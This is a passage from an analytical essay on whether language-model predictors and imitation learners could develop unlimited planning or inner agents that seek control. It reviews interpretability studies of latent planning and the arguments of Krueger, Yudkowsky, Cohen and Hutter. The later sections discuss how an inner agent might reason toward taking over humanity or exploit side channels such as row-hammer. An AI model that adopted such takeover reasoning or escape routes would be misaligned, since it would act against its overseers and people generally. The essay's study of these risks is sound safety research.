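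This answers the scenario in which a routine breaks out of the predictor by itself, but it works less well when somebody has turned the predictor into an imitation learner. If the predictor forecasts the office worker's keystrokes by planning towards his goal, the program will type the keystrokes that the planning routine returned. The protection then comes from the routine's inputs, because it plans for the goal that the predictor attributes to the worker, about as thoroughly as the predictor expects him to. If the predictor attributes the wrong goal, Taylor's worry applies again. If it misjudges his thoroughness, the imitation may be dangerously inexact even though the goal is right.

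### Tasks harder than writing the text

Yudkowsky (2023) argued in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* that a predictor trained on human text can become more capable than the humans who wrote it, because predicting a text can be much harder than writing it.

Yudkowsky's clearest example uses a hash function, which turns a piece of text into a short scrambled code. Computing the code from the text is easy, but recovering the text from the code is practically impossible if the function is well designed. Suppose a web page lists codes, each followed by the original text. The person who made the page only had to choose some texts and run the function. A predictor sees each code first, so it has to work backwards to predict the text. He also gives more ordinary examples. The results section of a scientific paper reports observations that the researchers may not have been able to predict. A writer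 may spend hours on a passage that a language model has to predict one word at a time, with a fixed number of computing steps for each. A person can make a mistake without effort, but predicting that particular mistake requires a detailed understanding of the person.

From this he concluded that the task is harder than being a human, and that a network would probably not solve it by thinking as humans do. In a later review of *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, one reader objected that the task of being a human is not capped at human intelligence either, since more intelligent people are better at it. A defender replied that the post was about training, which keeps rewarding improvement after a predictor reaches human ability. That narrower claim seems right, and it is enough to refute the idea that human data limits a predictor to human ability.

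However, we can infer little from this about what a network will learn. Suppose each text on the web page consists of ten random letters. A predictor that can't reverse the hash function does best by giving every letter the same probability, which results in a loss of about 47 bits per entry. Training would leave that loss in place and improve the predictor elsewhere. A comment on Yudkowsky's post makes the same point with a game of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but in encrypted form. Perfect play would require you to break the encryption, but you can win a third of the time by choosing at random.

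Another comment on the post is about whether a model does its most useful thinking to work out what a human would say, or through the human reasoning it predicts. Suppose we want to know how a news story will turn out. The model could predict the outcome directly, or it could predict what a person would write while reasoning about the story step by step. If the written reasoning gives better answers, then much of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps that humans take. The commenter thought direct prediction would be better in some respects, because a model has a lot of unspoken knowledge about news stories, but expected copying human steps to be more useful for most economically valuable work. As models became extremely capable, they would gain almost nothing from copying human steps, but the commenter expected AI to transform the world well before then.

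The distinction matters for dangerous planning because the two kinds would go wrong in different ways. Planning in order to predict happens inside the network, where nobody can read it, and it can be better than the planning of the person being predicted. But its result is a forecast of that person, so a brilliant plan that he would never think of should not appear in the output. Planning by way of prediction appears in the output, where the system can act on it, but it consists of steps that a human might write, so its quality depends on how well the model combines them.

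### What researchers have found inside networks

Researchers have looked for hidden planning by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read a coming word from the network's internal activity, and by altering that activity to see whether the output changes. A successful probe shows only that the activity contains information about the coming word. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a network that always writes the even numbers in order. A probe could read many future words from that network's activity, but nobody would call this planning.

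In the best-known experiment, published in March 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic altered the activity inside the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku as it completed a rhyming couplet. As Nainani and Watts describe it, the first line was "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the end of that line, before the model had written anything. The model then wrote a line ending in "like a starving rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, it wrote one ending in "a powerful habit" instead. The suppression changed the words leading up to the rhyme as well as the rhyme itself, which suggests that the network had been writing towards a chosen word.

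Claude 3.5 Haiku, like Claude 3 Sonnet, is not a pure predictor, so the result doesn't show that prediction alone produces this kind of look-ahead. Nainani and Watts provide the most direct evidence on this question, because they looked inside both the base version of Gemma-2-2B, which is a pure predictor, and the version that Google later trained to follow instructions. They counted a feature as planning only if it pointed towards a later word and suppressing it changed the next word, changed something in between, and removed the later word from the output.

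Given the carrot line, the instruction-trained Gemma produced a valid rhyme, "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", without meeting these requirements. Features for "habit" affected the output only at the last moment. The method was also applied to 60 short programming problems that the instruction-trained version had solved. It gave a clear result for 24 of them, with the model planning on 13 and improvising on 11. The base version solved all 11 improvisation problems but only 7 of the 13 planning problems. If its six failures had been spread at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been on planning problems only about 1.3% of the time.

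The base model's failures suggest that it did plan, but badly. In one problem, the model had to give a formula for the tetrahedral numbers, which count the balls in a triangular pyramid. The correct formula is $n(n+1)(n+2)/6$. Nainani and Watts found features in the base model that pointed to the "2" in $n+2$, but also features that pointed to a minus sign from a wrong formula. When they suppressed the minus-sign features, the base model wrote the correct formula. They conclude that instruction training refined planning that the model had already learned from prediction. The evidence comes from one small model and a handful of cases, but it shows that a model trained only to predict text can settle on part of its answer before reaching it.

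Hanna and Ameisen chose a simpler task, in which looking ahead should clearly improve the predictor's score. After "Someone who handles financial records is", the next word should be "an" if the word after it will be "accountant", so a predictor that has already identified "accountant" will predict the article better. They tested Qwen-3 models of several sizes on 458 such descriptions. The two smallest always chose "a", while the model with 14 billion parameters chose "an" correctly more than 80% of the time. Inside the larger model, features for "accountant" were active before the article, and suppressing them made the model worse at choosing "an". When a model had wrongly chosen "a", strengthening these features to five times their usual level often corrected the error, while strengthening random features did not.

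These were instruction-trained models too. Hanna and Ameisen tested the base versions' answers but didn't look inside those models. The larger base models were slightly better than the instruction-trained ones at choosing "an", so that behaviour doesn't require instruction training. On a second task, about how many dogs remain after some leave, only the instruction-trained models learned to write "is" before "1". The base models could do the subtraction, but didn't use the result to choose the verb.

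Longer plans were much rarer. Hanna and Ameisen call it *forward planning* when an internal representation causes the model to produce a particular word or idea later, and *backward planning* when that representation also shapes the preceding words to lead up to that word or idea. When they replaced the features for one rhyme with those for another at the end of a couplet's first line, the larger Qwen models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the words in between did not prepare for it. The models were no more likely to reach the new rhyme from the altered line than from the original one. They also strengthened features for particular words while the models continued children's stories. Even in the best case, only about 10% of the continuations were coherent, contained the word and had a lead-in adapted to it, such as "a recurring dream".

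In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) repeated the rhyming test across 14 models from three families. Probes could read the coming rhyme at the line break in the largest model of each family. To test whether the models used that information, they recorded a model's internal state while it read a line ending in a word such as "fear", then inserted that state while the model was continuing from a line ending in "fright". They tested five pairs of lines, with 20 completions each. The figures show how often the completion switched to the inserted rhyme.

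| Model | State inserted at the rhyming word | State inserted at the line break |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B used the information at the line break. The other models drew on the rhyming word itself as they generated text. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect in Gemma-3-27B to five attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. Even the Gemma-3-27B result is weaker than what the Haiku study found. Moving the sound "-ight" to the end of the line helps prepare for the rhyme, but it doesn't require the model to have chosen "night" or worked out how to reach that word. Ma and Rui do not say whether they used base or tuned versions of the models.

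Probes can mislead in story writing as well. Hanna and Ameisen asked models to continue a story by introducing an animal, and trained probes to predict the animal from the model's internal state. The probes did fairly well in some models. But when they replaced the internal state at the end of the prompt with one that had led to a different animal, fewer than 10% of the continuations switched to that animal.

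The survey *Large Language Models for Planning* (2025) describes two explanations for such findings. On the "pre-caching" hypothesis, a network computes some things specifically because they will help with later words. On the "breadcrumbs" hypothesis, it computes what helps with the present word, and this also happens to help later. The breadcrumbs hypothesis seems to fit smaller models better. *Internal Planning in Language Models* found that how far ahead models compute depends on the task. It also found that they keep some information about correct continuations they don't end up using, though their predictions draw mostly on recent computation. This suggests that models represent alternatives to some extent, but a planning routine would also have to compare them by how well they serve a goal.

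Networks that play games show more look-ahead. Nainani and Watts report that researchers looking inside the chess program Leela Chess Zero could read the best moves up to three turns ahead, counting each side's move as a turn. But Leela learned by playing to win against itself, not by predicting humans. Ma and Rui cite a closer case, in which networks trained to predict moves in the board game Othello came to represent the state of the board, and altering that representation changed their predictions. These networks had learned a model of the situation, which is one of the things planning requires, but this doesn't show that they used it to plan.

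Hanna and Ameisen suggest that prediction produces little backward planning because such planning is hard to learn. A network needs different mechanisms for articles and couplets, so it learns to plan only after easier improvements run out. They also point out that during training, the network always receives the real text so far, whatever it predicted. If it predicts "a" where the writer wrote "an", it loses some score on that word, but it then predicts the next word from a context that contains "an". A system that had to continue from its own mistakes would lose more by failing to look ahead. For this reason, they think some forms of reinforcement learning may create more pressure to plan.

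All of this evidence is about capacity, and the capacity it shows is modest. The networks sometimes computed a later word and used it to choose an earlier one. None of the experiments tested whether a pure predictor contains a routine that can take any goal and a model of people, money or computers, and return steps that would work. Hanna and Ameisen found that the mechanisms differ from task to task, which counts against a single general routine in the models they studied. But those models are small compared with today's leading systems, and look-ahead generally increased with size in the Qwen family, although the 70-billion-parameter Llama shows that size alone doesn't guarantee it. The experiments also don't address prediction or aim. Finding a feature for "accountant" doesn't show how likely a model is to predict a coup, or whether it is choosing its words to bring one about.

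A predictor also doesn't need to hold a whole plan internally if it can write the plan down. Human text contains many documents in which a strategist lists the options, rejects some and works out the next step. A predictor that continues such a document can read its own earlier lines, so it only has to compute one step at a time. A person could review the written plan before anyone acted on it, but a fully automatic imitation learner would act without this review.

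## Would a preference for simple explanations turn human planning into unlimited planning?

A network that learned to plan from human examples would also have to learn the limits of human planning. People settle for a decent option instead of searching for the best one, care less about the distant future, and drop projects that become tedious. A planning routine without these limits is shorter to describe, so a network biased towards simplicity might learn to plan without them.

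### Krueger's argument

In *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, David Krueger argued that a flexible model with a reasonable simplicity bias, trained to imitate human decisions, should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning. But we shouldn't expect it to learn exactly the right process, so it might plan towards something people don't want. It would then probably seek things that help with almost any goal, such as money and control, which would make it dangerous.

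Krueger gives the example of a person who plans over a limited stretch of time, or whose utility is bounded. Utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the planner, and it is bounded if it can never exceed some fixed level. Suppose a restaurant owner thinks about the next five years, and three busy restaurants would fully satisfy her. She has no reason to want a thousand. A planner with her tastes but unbounded utility would always gain from opening another restaurant. A planner with no time limit would count profits centuries away, and might accept decades of sacrifice to secure them. Krueger worries that a model could learn how she plans but miss either limit.

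He was quite unsure how much this matters, and he allowed that an approximation might be good enough for its mistakes to be harmless. In a later discussion he clarified that he was worried about superhuman planning, which he presumed to be simpler on most reasonable priors, rather than roughly human planning with a slightly wrong goal. (A prior is the weight a learner gives each explanation before it sees any data.) He also said his argument came from an intuition that a simplicity bias favours something like a planning process over something like a lookup table, which is a stored list of situations and responses. That intuition is plausible, but it doesn't show that a simplicity bias would favour an unlimited planner over a limited one.

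### What the record shows about human limits

Cohen and Hutter restate Krueger's argument in terms of optimal action. They argue that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler concept than "accomplish X as a human would". At some point, an imitator will therefore model certain human actions as accomplishing X optimally, because that is the simplest description of them. It will then act optimally in similar contexts, which usually involves taking control of humanity so that nothing can interfere with X.

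Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to model its whole dataset. In a few contexts, everything people did may happen to have been optimal, and a predictor trained only on those contexts could not distinguish human planning from optimal planning. But a model of the whole dataset would then have to treat people as optimal planners in those few contexts and as ordinary humans in most others, which Cohen and Hutter find curiously cumbersome. A dataset of only optimal actions would avoid this problem, but they doubt anyone could assemble one, because people generally can't recognise which actions are optimal.

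They also deny that any human action looks optimal in the relevant sense. An author who agonises for hours over the wording of a paper is being very thorough, but this is clearly different from taking over the world to make sure the paper succeeds. They think Krueger, like Yudkowsky, confuses ordinary human competence with the kind that would use every available resource.

This is a good reply to the argument as they restate it, but Krueger's own example, a restaurant owner without a time limit, is harder to dismiss. She could have human tastes, knowledge and forgetfulness, and differ from the people in the data only in lacking the limit, so she is not an optimal planner. The data can rule her out only if it contains decisions that people would have made differently without the limit.

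A critic in the later discussion made a similar point about Bayesian predictors. For every possible goal, such a predictor would include the hypothesis that the person plans towards it with superhuman skill. The critic thought that the data would eliminate all these hypotheses at once, since the person never takes over the world. That fact alone may not be enough, because a person with an ordinary job and bank balance might fail to take over the world however well he planned. But his everyday behaviour, such as leaving his tax return until the last night, would refute the hypotheses anyway.

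Krueger called this a very good argument and said he was still deciding how decisive it was. He was picturing a neural network rather than an ideal Bayesian, and he thought networks often learn through a series of sudden insights followed by corrections. A network might first discover planning, and plan without human limits until it learned that people plan over short periods, with rules of thumb and various restrictions.

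### The dispute in bits

An invented calculation helps show what the two sides disagree about. An explanation's description length, $L$, is the number of bits needed to write it down. A learner with a simplicity bias gives each explanation a starting weight of $2^{-L}$, so every extra bit halves the weight. It then multiplies that weight by the probability the explanation gave to the data. Rescaling the resulting weights so that they sum to 1 gives the posterior.

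Suppose that an unlimited planner takes 1,000 bits to describe and a human-like planner takes 1,200, because describing the limits takes another 200. The unlimited planner starts with an advantage of $2^{200}$. Call a decision *telling* if the two explanations predict it differently, such as the restaurant owner's decision to close on Sundays. Suppose that each telling decision costs the unlimited planner one bit, meaning that it gave the person's actual choice half the probability that the human-like planner did. After $n$ telling decisions,

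$$\log_2 \frac{w_{\text{human-like}}}{w_{\text{unlimited}}} = n - 200.$$

The two planners are equally probable after 200 decisions that distinguish between them. After 300, the human-like planner is $2^{100}$ times as probable, which effectively rules out the unlimited planner. The assumed penalty of one bit per decision also favours the unlimited planner, because one that never makes mistakes gives some human choices a probability of zero, and a single such choice would eliminate it.

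Another possible explanation is a *switching planner*, which is human-like wherever data exists and unlimited everywhere else. Suppose its description takes 1,230 bits, 30 more than the human-like planner's, because it includes where the switch happens. The table adds each explanation's description length to the bits it has lost on the data. The explanation with the lowest total has the most weight.

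| Telling decisions seen | Unlimited planner | Human-like planner | Switching planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,200 | 1,230 |
| 200 | 1,200 | 1,200 | 1,230 |
| 300 | 1,300 | 1,200 | 1,230 |
| 1,000 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 1,230 |

The switching planner makes the same predictions as the human-like planner in every context that the data contains. Its odds relative to the human-like planner therefore stay at their initial value of $2^{-30}$, or about one in a billion, however much data arrives.

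Cohen and Hutter's point about the whole dataset therefore rules out the unlimited planner but not the switching planner. Their only objection to the switching planner is that it is cumbersome, and how strong that objection is depends on how many extra bits the switching planner needs.

By the same calculation, Krueger's window lasts until the learner has seen 200 decisions that reveal a given limit. For limits that affect everyday behaviour, such as laziness, the learner would reach that number very early in training, before anyone used the predictor. If a limit affected only one decision in a hundred million, the learner would have to see 20 billion decisions to reach it.

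### How many bits does the exception take?

The human-like planner may consist of a general planner and a set of limits. The switching planner could then reuse all of it and add only a condition for skipping the limits, and 30 bits are enough to pick one condition out of about a billion. If the switching planner instead had to contain two complete planners and a list of contexts for each, it would be longer than the human-like planner by 1,000 bits or more. Cohen and Hutter seem to have something like this in mind.

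| Extra length of the switching planner | Its share of the weight against the human-like planner |
| --- | --- |
| 1,000 bits | less than 1 in $10^{300}$ |
| 30 bits | about 1 in a billion |
| 10 bits | about 1 in 1,000 |
| 0 bits | 1 in 2 |
| −10 bits | about 999 in 1,000 |

There could also be many switching planners with slightly different conditions. A thousand of them, each 30 bits longer than the human-like planner, would together have odds of about one in a million. But there could also be many harmless variants. A planner that is human-like in familiar situations and does nothing in unfamiliar ones is no harder to describe than a dangerous one, so we can't assume that most of the leftover weight belongs to dangerous explanations.

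The last row of the table, where the length is negative, describes a limit that the data never tests. Suppose the provincial governor who always stepped down would refuse to seize the country even if nobody could stop him, and that describing this refusal takes 40 bits. If nobody in the data ever gets that chance, including the description doesn't improve any prediction. An explanation without it fits just as well and is 40 bits shorter, so a preference for simplicity favours it by a factor of $2^{40}$. This explanation needs no cumbersome switch, because it just leaves out the limit. This seems to me the most worrying version of Krueger's argument, and the rest of the dataset answers it only if it contains evidence about the limit.

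People often return lost wallets when nobody would know if they kept them, and pass up easy chances to cheat their friends. If a governor gives up power out of the same respect for other people, a learner needs that trait to predict his everyday conduct. It would need a longer description to add that the trait stops when the stakes are high, so a preference for simple explanations favours keeping the trait there too. This argument fails if he stepped down only because he had to.

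Cohen and Hutter consider another version of the argument that they don't attribute to Krueger. In the messy systems that people are likely to build, a learner might give weight to a wrong explanation merely because it is a small edit away from the right one. They answer that training rewards an explanation for its own fit to the data, not for the fit of similar explanations. An advanced learner that is a small edit away from a better explanation will probably make the edit. This answer works for errors that lower the training score. But a switching planner fits the data perfectly, so only the simplicity bias would push the learner to remove its exception.

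An ideal Bayesian imitator that sampled from this posterior would follow the switching planner in about one in a billion of its runs in unfamiliar situations, or about once every three years at a million such runs a day. Some proposed learning methods would avoid this by discarding explanations with very low weight. A neural network finishes training with a single set of parameters instead of a weighted list of explanations, so the odds are at best a rough guide to where its training might end up.

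### What a neural network finds simple

The length of a description depends on the language it is written in. Anyone can invent a programming language in which a particular planner takes a single symbol. Description lengths can differ between languages by any amount, so a gap of 30 bits in one language could disappear or reverse in another. To apply the calculation to a network, we would need to know what is simple for that network.

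There is good evidence that networks have some simplicity bias. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) describes how Mingard and colleagues gave a small network random parameters and looked at which function it computed. Functions with short descriptions came up more often, and this held for different ways of choosing the parameters. *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026) goes further and claims that the common practice of keeping a network's weights small already amounts to a very strong preference for short programs. But *Solomonoff induction* questions whether the bias Mingard and colleagues found can stand in for a universal preference for simplicity, arguing that a network has restrictive assumptions of its own, like every other learning method.

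Theorems in classical learning theory show that a learner restricted to a simple *class* of models will do about as well on new cases as on its training data. Recent explanations of deep learning appeal instead to the simplicity of the individual model that training selects, and *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) argues that no theorem connects this to good performance on new cases. The classical theorems also assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the training data, which would not be true of a situation in which takeover first becomes possible. So neither Krueger nor his critics can infer from Occam's razor alone whether a network will drop human limits or keep them.

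An unlimited planner would be short to write but impossibly slow to run. Perfect chess has the same problem. A program could try every sequence of moves and choose the best, but no computer could finish the search. In a 2022 online discussion of imitation, one participant pointed out that many very simple hypotheses take too long to calculate for a transformer, the usual design for language models, to represent them. Another replied that speed only determines which algorithms fit inside the network, and that among those that fit, the usual penalties on a network's parameters would favour simple ones over fast ones.

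Even so, a network could only approximate an unlimited planner, and the shortcuts in that approximation would take bits to describe, so I doubt Krueger's presumption that superhuman planning is simpler for a network. His examples still hold, though, because removing a time limit need not make planning slower. If the restaurant owner counts each year's profits at 80% of the previous year's, a planner could count them at 99.9% by changing one number.

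The nearest thing to a test of the calculation is Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*. They assume that a learner picks the explanation with the lowest total of description length and bits lost on the data, as in the table above. If explanation 1 is shorter but loses more bits per example, the learner should switch to explanation 2 when the number of examples reaches

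$$N^* = \frac{L_2 - L_1}{d_1 - d_2},$$

where $L$ is an explanation's length and $d$ is its loss per example. With the invented numbers, this gives $200/1 = 200$.

They trained networks to classify handwritten digits as smaller or greater than 5. The digit's colour was a simple but unreliable clue, its shape was more complex but reliable, and a watermark at the edge of the image was very informative but required the network to memorise many patterns. They estimated description lengths by measuring how quickly a network learned to use each clue by itself. With little data, networks relied on colour, and with more data they switched to shape. In a second set-up, networks switched from shape to the watermark. Across all the variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. The networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden jump.

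This supports the part of the calculation in which the human-like planner overtakes the unlimited one. It doesn't test the switching planner, because the experiment's competing clues made different predictions on the training data. The second set-up also shows that more data can make a network less reliable in new settings. The watermark improved predictions in training, but a network that depended on it would fail where the watermarks were unfamiliar.

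Marty and colleagues add that earlier training can make an explanation simpler for a network, because the network already contains some of the explanation's parts. An unlimited planner might be simple to describe for a language model trained on a lot of economics and game theory, which often describe ideal planners. The model has also been trained on many novels and biographies, which should make human limits simpler to describe too.

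### Predicting drivers on unfamiliar roads

*On complementing end-to-end human behavior predictors with planning* (Sun, Jia and Dragan, 2021) compared two predictors of human driving, using recordings of real traffic. One was a neural network that predicted a car's future path directly from its recent movements. The other had a built-in planner, based on the assumption that drivers want to make progress, drive smoothly, keep their distance and so on. It learned from the data how much drivers care about each of these, then computed the path that best served those preferences.

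Sun and colleagues tested both predictors on traffic like their training data, then changed the conditions. In one experiment, every car in the training data left a roundabout by the same exit, while the test included the other exits. In another, the test used different maps. In a third, they added noise to the observed positions. The figures are the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual paths.

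| Change at test time | Network, familiar | Planner, familiar | Network, changed | Planner, changed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New exits | 0.53 | 0.72 | 2.96 | 0.80 |
| New maps | 0.37 | 0.82 | 1.69 | 1.06 |
| Added noise | 0.36 | 0.82 | 7.09 | 1.04 |

The network predicted better than the planner in familiar conditions and much worse in the changed ones. In the roundabout experiment, it sometimes predicted a sharp turn towards the familiar exit or a path straight through an obstacle, even though both predictors had the car's route. The planner's predicted paths stayed on the road.

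This network seems to have learned habits, whereas on Krueger's account we might expect a network that imitates drivers to learn that drivers plan. It was small by current standards and had only 1,948 training examples in the roundabout experiment, so a larger model with more data might well have learned to plan. Still, the result shows that a network can predict accurately in familiar settings without planning, and that such a network can fail in ways unrelated to ambitious goals.

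The planner extrapolated sensibly even though it treated drivers as more rational than they are. But it planned only a short distance ahead, towards goals that the researchers had chosen, so idealising the drivers did little harm. The experiment included no case of a planner discovering a new and extreme way to achieve its goals.

Sun and colleagues also trained five copies of the network on the same data, with different starting parameters, to see whether disagreement among them would reveal unfamiliar situations. The copies often agreed on the same wrong prediction. Sun and colleagues suggest that the training method pushes all the copies towards similar explanations. If networks share an inductive bias this consistently, we could not rely on comparing several of them to expose a shared mistake, such as a missing limit.

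A separate classifier did better at catching errors. Although trained only on familiar traffic, it recognised bad predictions in the roundabout test with 85% accuracy by detecting signs such as a car leaving the road. Switching to the planner whenever the classifier flagged a prediction as bad cut the average error from 2.96 to 0.68 metres. This gives some support to Jessica Taylor's expectation that a judge could generalise well enough to catch crude misbehaviour. It also fits her worry about subtler misbehaviour, since a plausible but wrong path could get past the classifier.

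### Any behaviour is optimal for some goal

Cohen and Hutter's claim that human behaviour is plainly not optimal depends on what we think people want. The restaurant owner's decision to close on Sundays is poor planning if she wants only profit, but it makes sense if she also wants a day with her children. We could therefore still describe her as an unlimited planner, despite the decisions that seem to count against this, by attributing a more complicated goal to her.

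*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) represents a person's behaviour as $\pi = p(R)$, where $R$ is a reward function that gives how much the person values each action in each situation, and $p$ is a planner that turns those values into behaviour. The paper proves that for every behaviour $\pi$ and every reward function $R$, there is some planner $p$ with $p(R) = \pi$. We therefore can't infer what people want from what they do unless we assume something about how they plan.

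A preference for simplicity does not solve the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong construct three pairs of planner and reward that are about as simple as any pair that fits the behaviour:

- a person who wants nothing and whose planner just outputs $\pi$;
- a person who is perfectly rational and wants only to do exactly what $\pi$ prescribes;
- a person who is perfectly anti-rational and wants to avoid everything that $\pi$ prescribes.

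They also show that if $(p, R)$ fits the behaviour, so does $(-p, -R)$, in which the person has the opposite goals and pursues them in the opposite way. The two pairs are about equally complex. The pair we would call reasonable is probably more complex than the three artificial ones, because it has to include a lot of detail about human irrationality. For example, people offer more for goods after thinking about an unrelated high number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

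The theorem assumes that the learner already knows how the person would behave in every situation. A pure imitator with that knowledge would not need to separate goals from planning, since it could just do what the person would do. All three artificial pairs would lead it to the same behaviour, so none of them is dangerous by itself.

The theorem matters if a learner keeps the goal and replaces the planner, as Krueger fears. Suppose a learner models the restaurant owner as someone who wants the opposite of what she really wants and always chooses the worst way to get it. This model predicts her behaviour perfectly. But if the learner then replaced the bad planning with competent planning, it would pursue everything she hates. When the learner has her goals wrong, removing a limit on planning could produce almost anything, not just the excess of restaurants that might result if it had them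 right.

### When the right explanation is missing

The calculation in bits assumed that the learner could represent the human process that produced the data. This condition is called *realizability*. A participant in the 2022 discussion noted that Bayesian learning usually needs realizability to imitate exactly, and that the networks of the time were too small to contain a brain. A larger network might fit a description of the brain, but the description would be so long that its starting weight would be tiny. The participant expected this to favour rival explanations that contain agents with their own aims.

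A commenter on Krueger's post suggested that the shortest program that reproduces a terabyte of human decisions might be a simulation of the whole universe, with a pointer to the hard drive that stores them. Such a program would not need to describe human limits separately, because they would follow from simulating the people. But nobody could run it, so a practical learner has to choose among approximations.

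When every available explanation is wrong, more data favours the one that predicts the data best. Suppose a learner can represent people only as a large set of habits, which loses 0.3 bits per decision compared with the truth, or as ideal planners who make random mistakes, which loses 0.2 bits. After 1,000 decisions, the ideal-planner explanation is 100 bits ahead, apart from any difference in the lengths of the two explanations. The learner would assign it almost all the probability, even though real human mistakes are systematic.

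Researchers use this model, which they call *noisy rationality*. It makes the probability of an action proportional to the exponential of its value. Mindermann and Armstrong report that it fits human behaviour in various datasets better than some alternatives, but fails where people deviate from rationality in systematic ways. Suppose that opening on Sunday is worth one unit more to the restaurant owner than closing. The odds that she opens are then $e^1$, or about 2.7 to 1, so she closes on 27% of Sundays and looks human. Now suppose she can take control of every restaurant in the country, and that this is worth 20 units more to her than declining. The odds that she takes control are $e^{20}$, or nearly 500 million to 1. The random mistakes that made her look human almost disappear when the stakes are this high. A bound on her utility would prevent this by capping the value of the takeover,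 so it matters whether a learner infers the bound.

Exact imitation is out of reach, so in practice we need to know which errors are safe. Yudkowsky discussed this with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had proposed building capable systems out of many imitations of people. Yudkowsky accepted that an exact imitation of a trustworthy person would be as trustworthy as the person, but he thought it would be extremely hard to achieve, harder than outperforming the person. For example, a Go program that plays exactly like the nineteenth-century master Shusaku is harder to build than one that beats him. Similarly, a person is much more intelligent than a pocket calculator but can't imitate one without pencil and paper.

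Yudkowsky thought that the safety of an inexact imitation depended entirely on the kind of error it made. He would be fairly comfortable with an imitation that behaved just like Christiano with five fewer IQ points, but not with one that people merely couldn't tell from a human, because it could have any harmful property that people can't detect. His example was a program that solves Rubik's cubes as requested while also using the computer's memory to send out phone signals.

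Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible but said his approach didn't depend on it. He thought misalignment results from specific optimisation pressures within a system. He hoped to train imitations that made plenty of mistakes but never optimised for anything harmful, so that their errors would make them less competent without making them dangerous. He expected to need additional tools, including a more capable overseer that could inspect how the imitation reached its decisions.

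Christiano's hope is reasonable for random errors, since a random change to a plan usually makes it worse. Krueger worries about an error that a simplicity bias would produce consistently and that leaves the plan working. An imitator that misjudges what the restaurant owner's customers like will run a worse restaurant, but one that misses the limit on what she wants could run it excellently and never stop expanding.

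## Could a planner with aims of its own arise inside the predictor?

The planners that worry Krueger lack human limits, but they still plan for goals that the predictor attributes to people. A network might also come to contain an *inner agent*, a part that plans for a goal of its own and uses the network's output to achieve it. Such a part would have an aim in the same sense as the embezzling bookkeeper does. It could work out how to take over from general knowledge, without an example to copy. Anyone who argues from absence therefore has to show that training on prediction would not produce an inner agent.

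### Deciding what to think about

Yudkowsky suggested one way it might happen in a 2008 essay, "Dreams of Friendliness". Cohen and Hutter restate his argument in five steps:

1. To imitate people, a system predicts what they would do.
2. Very good prediction sometimes requires decisions about what to attend to and what to think about.
3. Those decisions must serve a goal, which is to make the prediction accurate.
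4. For most goals, the best strategy is to gain complete control over humanity, if possible, and then direct all resources towards the goal.
5. The part of the system that makes the decisions will recognise this and act on it.

The second and third steps are plausible. Suppose a predictor must continue a detective novel at the point where the inspector names the murderer. It could use its limited computation to analyse the suspects' alibis, the author's habits in earlier books, or a remark in the third chapter. The best choice differs from book to book, so a good predictor can't make it in advance. In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a 2021 post by Cohen, one participant expected even the simplest good prediction algorithm to reason about which aspects of reality matter and then attend to those.

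Cohen and Hutter reject the last two steps. They note that seizing control makes most sense for long-term goals, whereas accurate prediction is a short-term goal. But their main objection is about what the inner agent would believe. To choose between two lines of thought, the agent needs a model of what each would lead to, and Cohen and Hutter describe two such models.

*Model N* covers only the computation that produces the prediction. It estimates how accurate the prediction will be, given a choice of what to think about. *Model M* treats the same choice as a change to the state of a particular computer on Earth, with consequences for the world outside. Those consequences would have to travel through a side channel, an unintended physical effect of running a program. In a row-hammer attack, for example, a program reads one part of a computer's memory so often that bits flip in the neighbouring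 part.

Both models fit everything the agent has experienced, because engineers take great care to prevent a computation from affecting anything outside the machine before it finishes. Model N is simpler, so the agent should believe it. An agent that believes Model N has no reason to look for a side channel, so it is unlikely to find the evidence that would favour Model M.

Even if a predictor of human behaviour already needs a detailed model of the Earth, including its computers, Cohen and Hutter argue that this doesn't give it Model M. A model of the Earth includes only the choice the agent actually makes, while a planner also has to evaluate the choices it doesn't make. A film of a railway junction shows which way each train went, but to work out where a train would have gone otherwise, we also need to know which lever moves which points. Model M needs a similar connection between the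 agent's choices and one particular machine, and no amount of knowledge about the Earth's physics supplies it.

It is unclear how much longer this makes Model M, since a network that knows a lot about data centres might need only a short pointer to the right machine. But even if Model M has some weight, the agent can gain little by acting on it, because the prediction score has a maximum. If the novel has eight equally likely suspects, the predictor expects to lose three bits on the murderer's name, so total control of the Earth could save it at most three bits. If it gives Model M a probability of one in a billion, acting on it is worth at most three billionths of a bit, which is less than checking another alibi would be worth. Branwen's HQU was different because the reward it could imagine had no such limit.

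The reply is weaker for a system that can search the web or run programs before it answers. Its choices about what to investigate have visible effects outside the computation, and it could learn a model in which those choices matter. A network trained only on stored records gets no such experience during training.

### Beings that reproduce the data

Another argument starts from an idealised predictor that considers every possible explanation of its data. In the 1960s, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed giving every computer program a starting weight that halves with each additional bit of length. The probability of a string of data $x$ is then the total weight of the programs that print it:

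$$U(x) = \sum_{k \text{ prints } x} 2^{-L_k}.$$

This is the *universal prior*, or Solomonoff prior. A predictor that has seen 0101 compares $U(01010)$ with $U(01011)$ to predict the next bit. No computer can carry out the full calculation, but many theorists treat it as a standard for ideal prediction. A program's weight doesn't depend on how long it runs, so a program that simulates a universe for billions of years can have more weight than one that has slightly longer code but finishes in a second.

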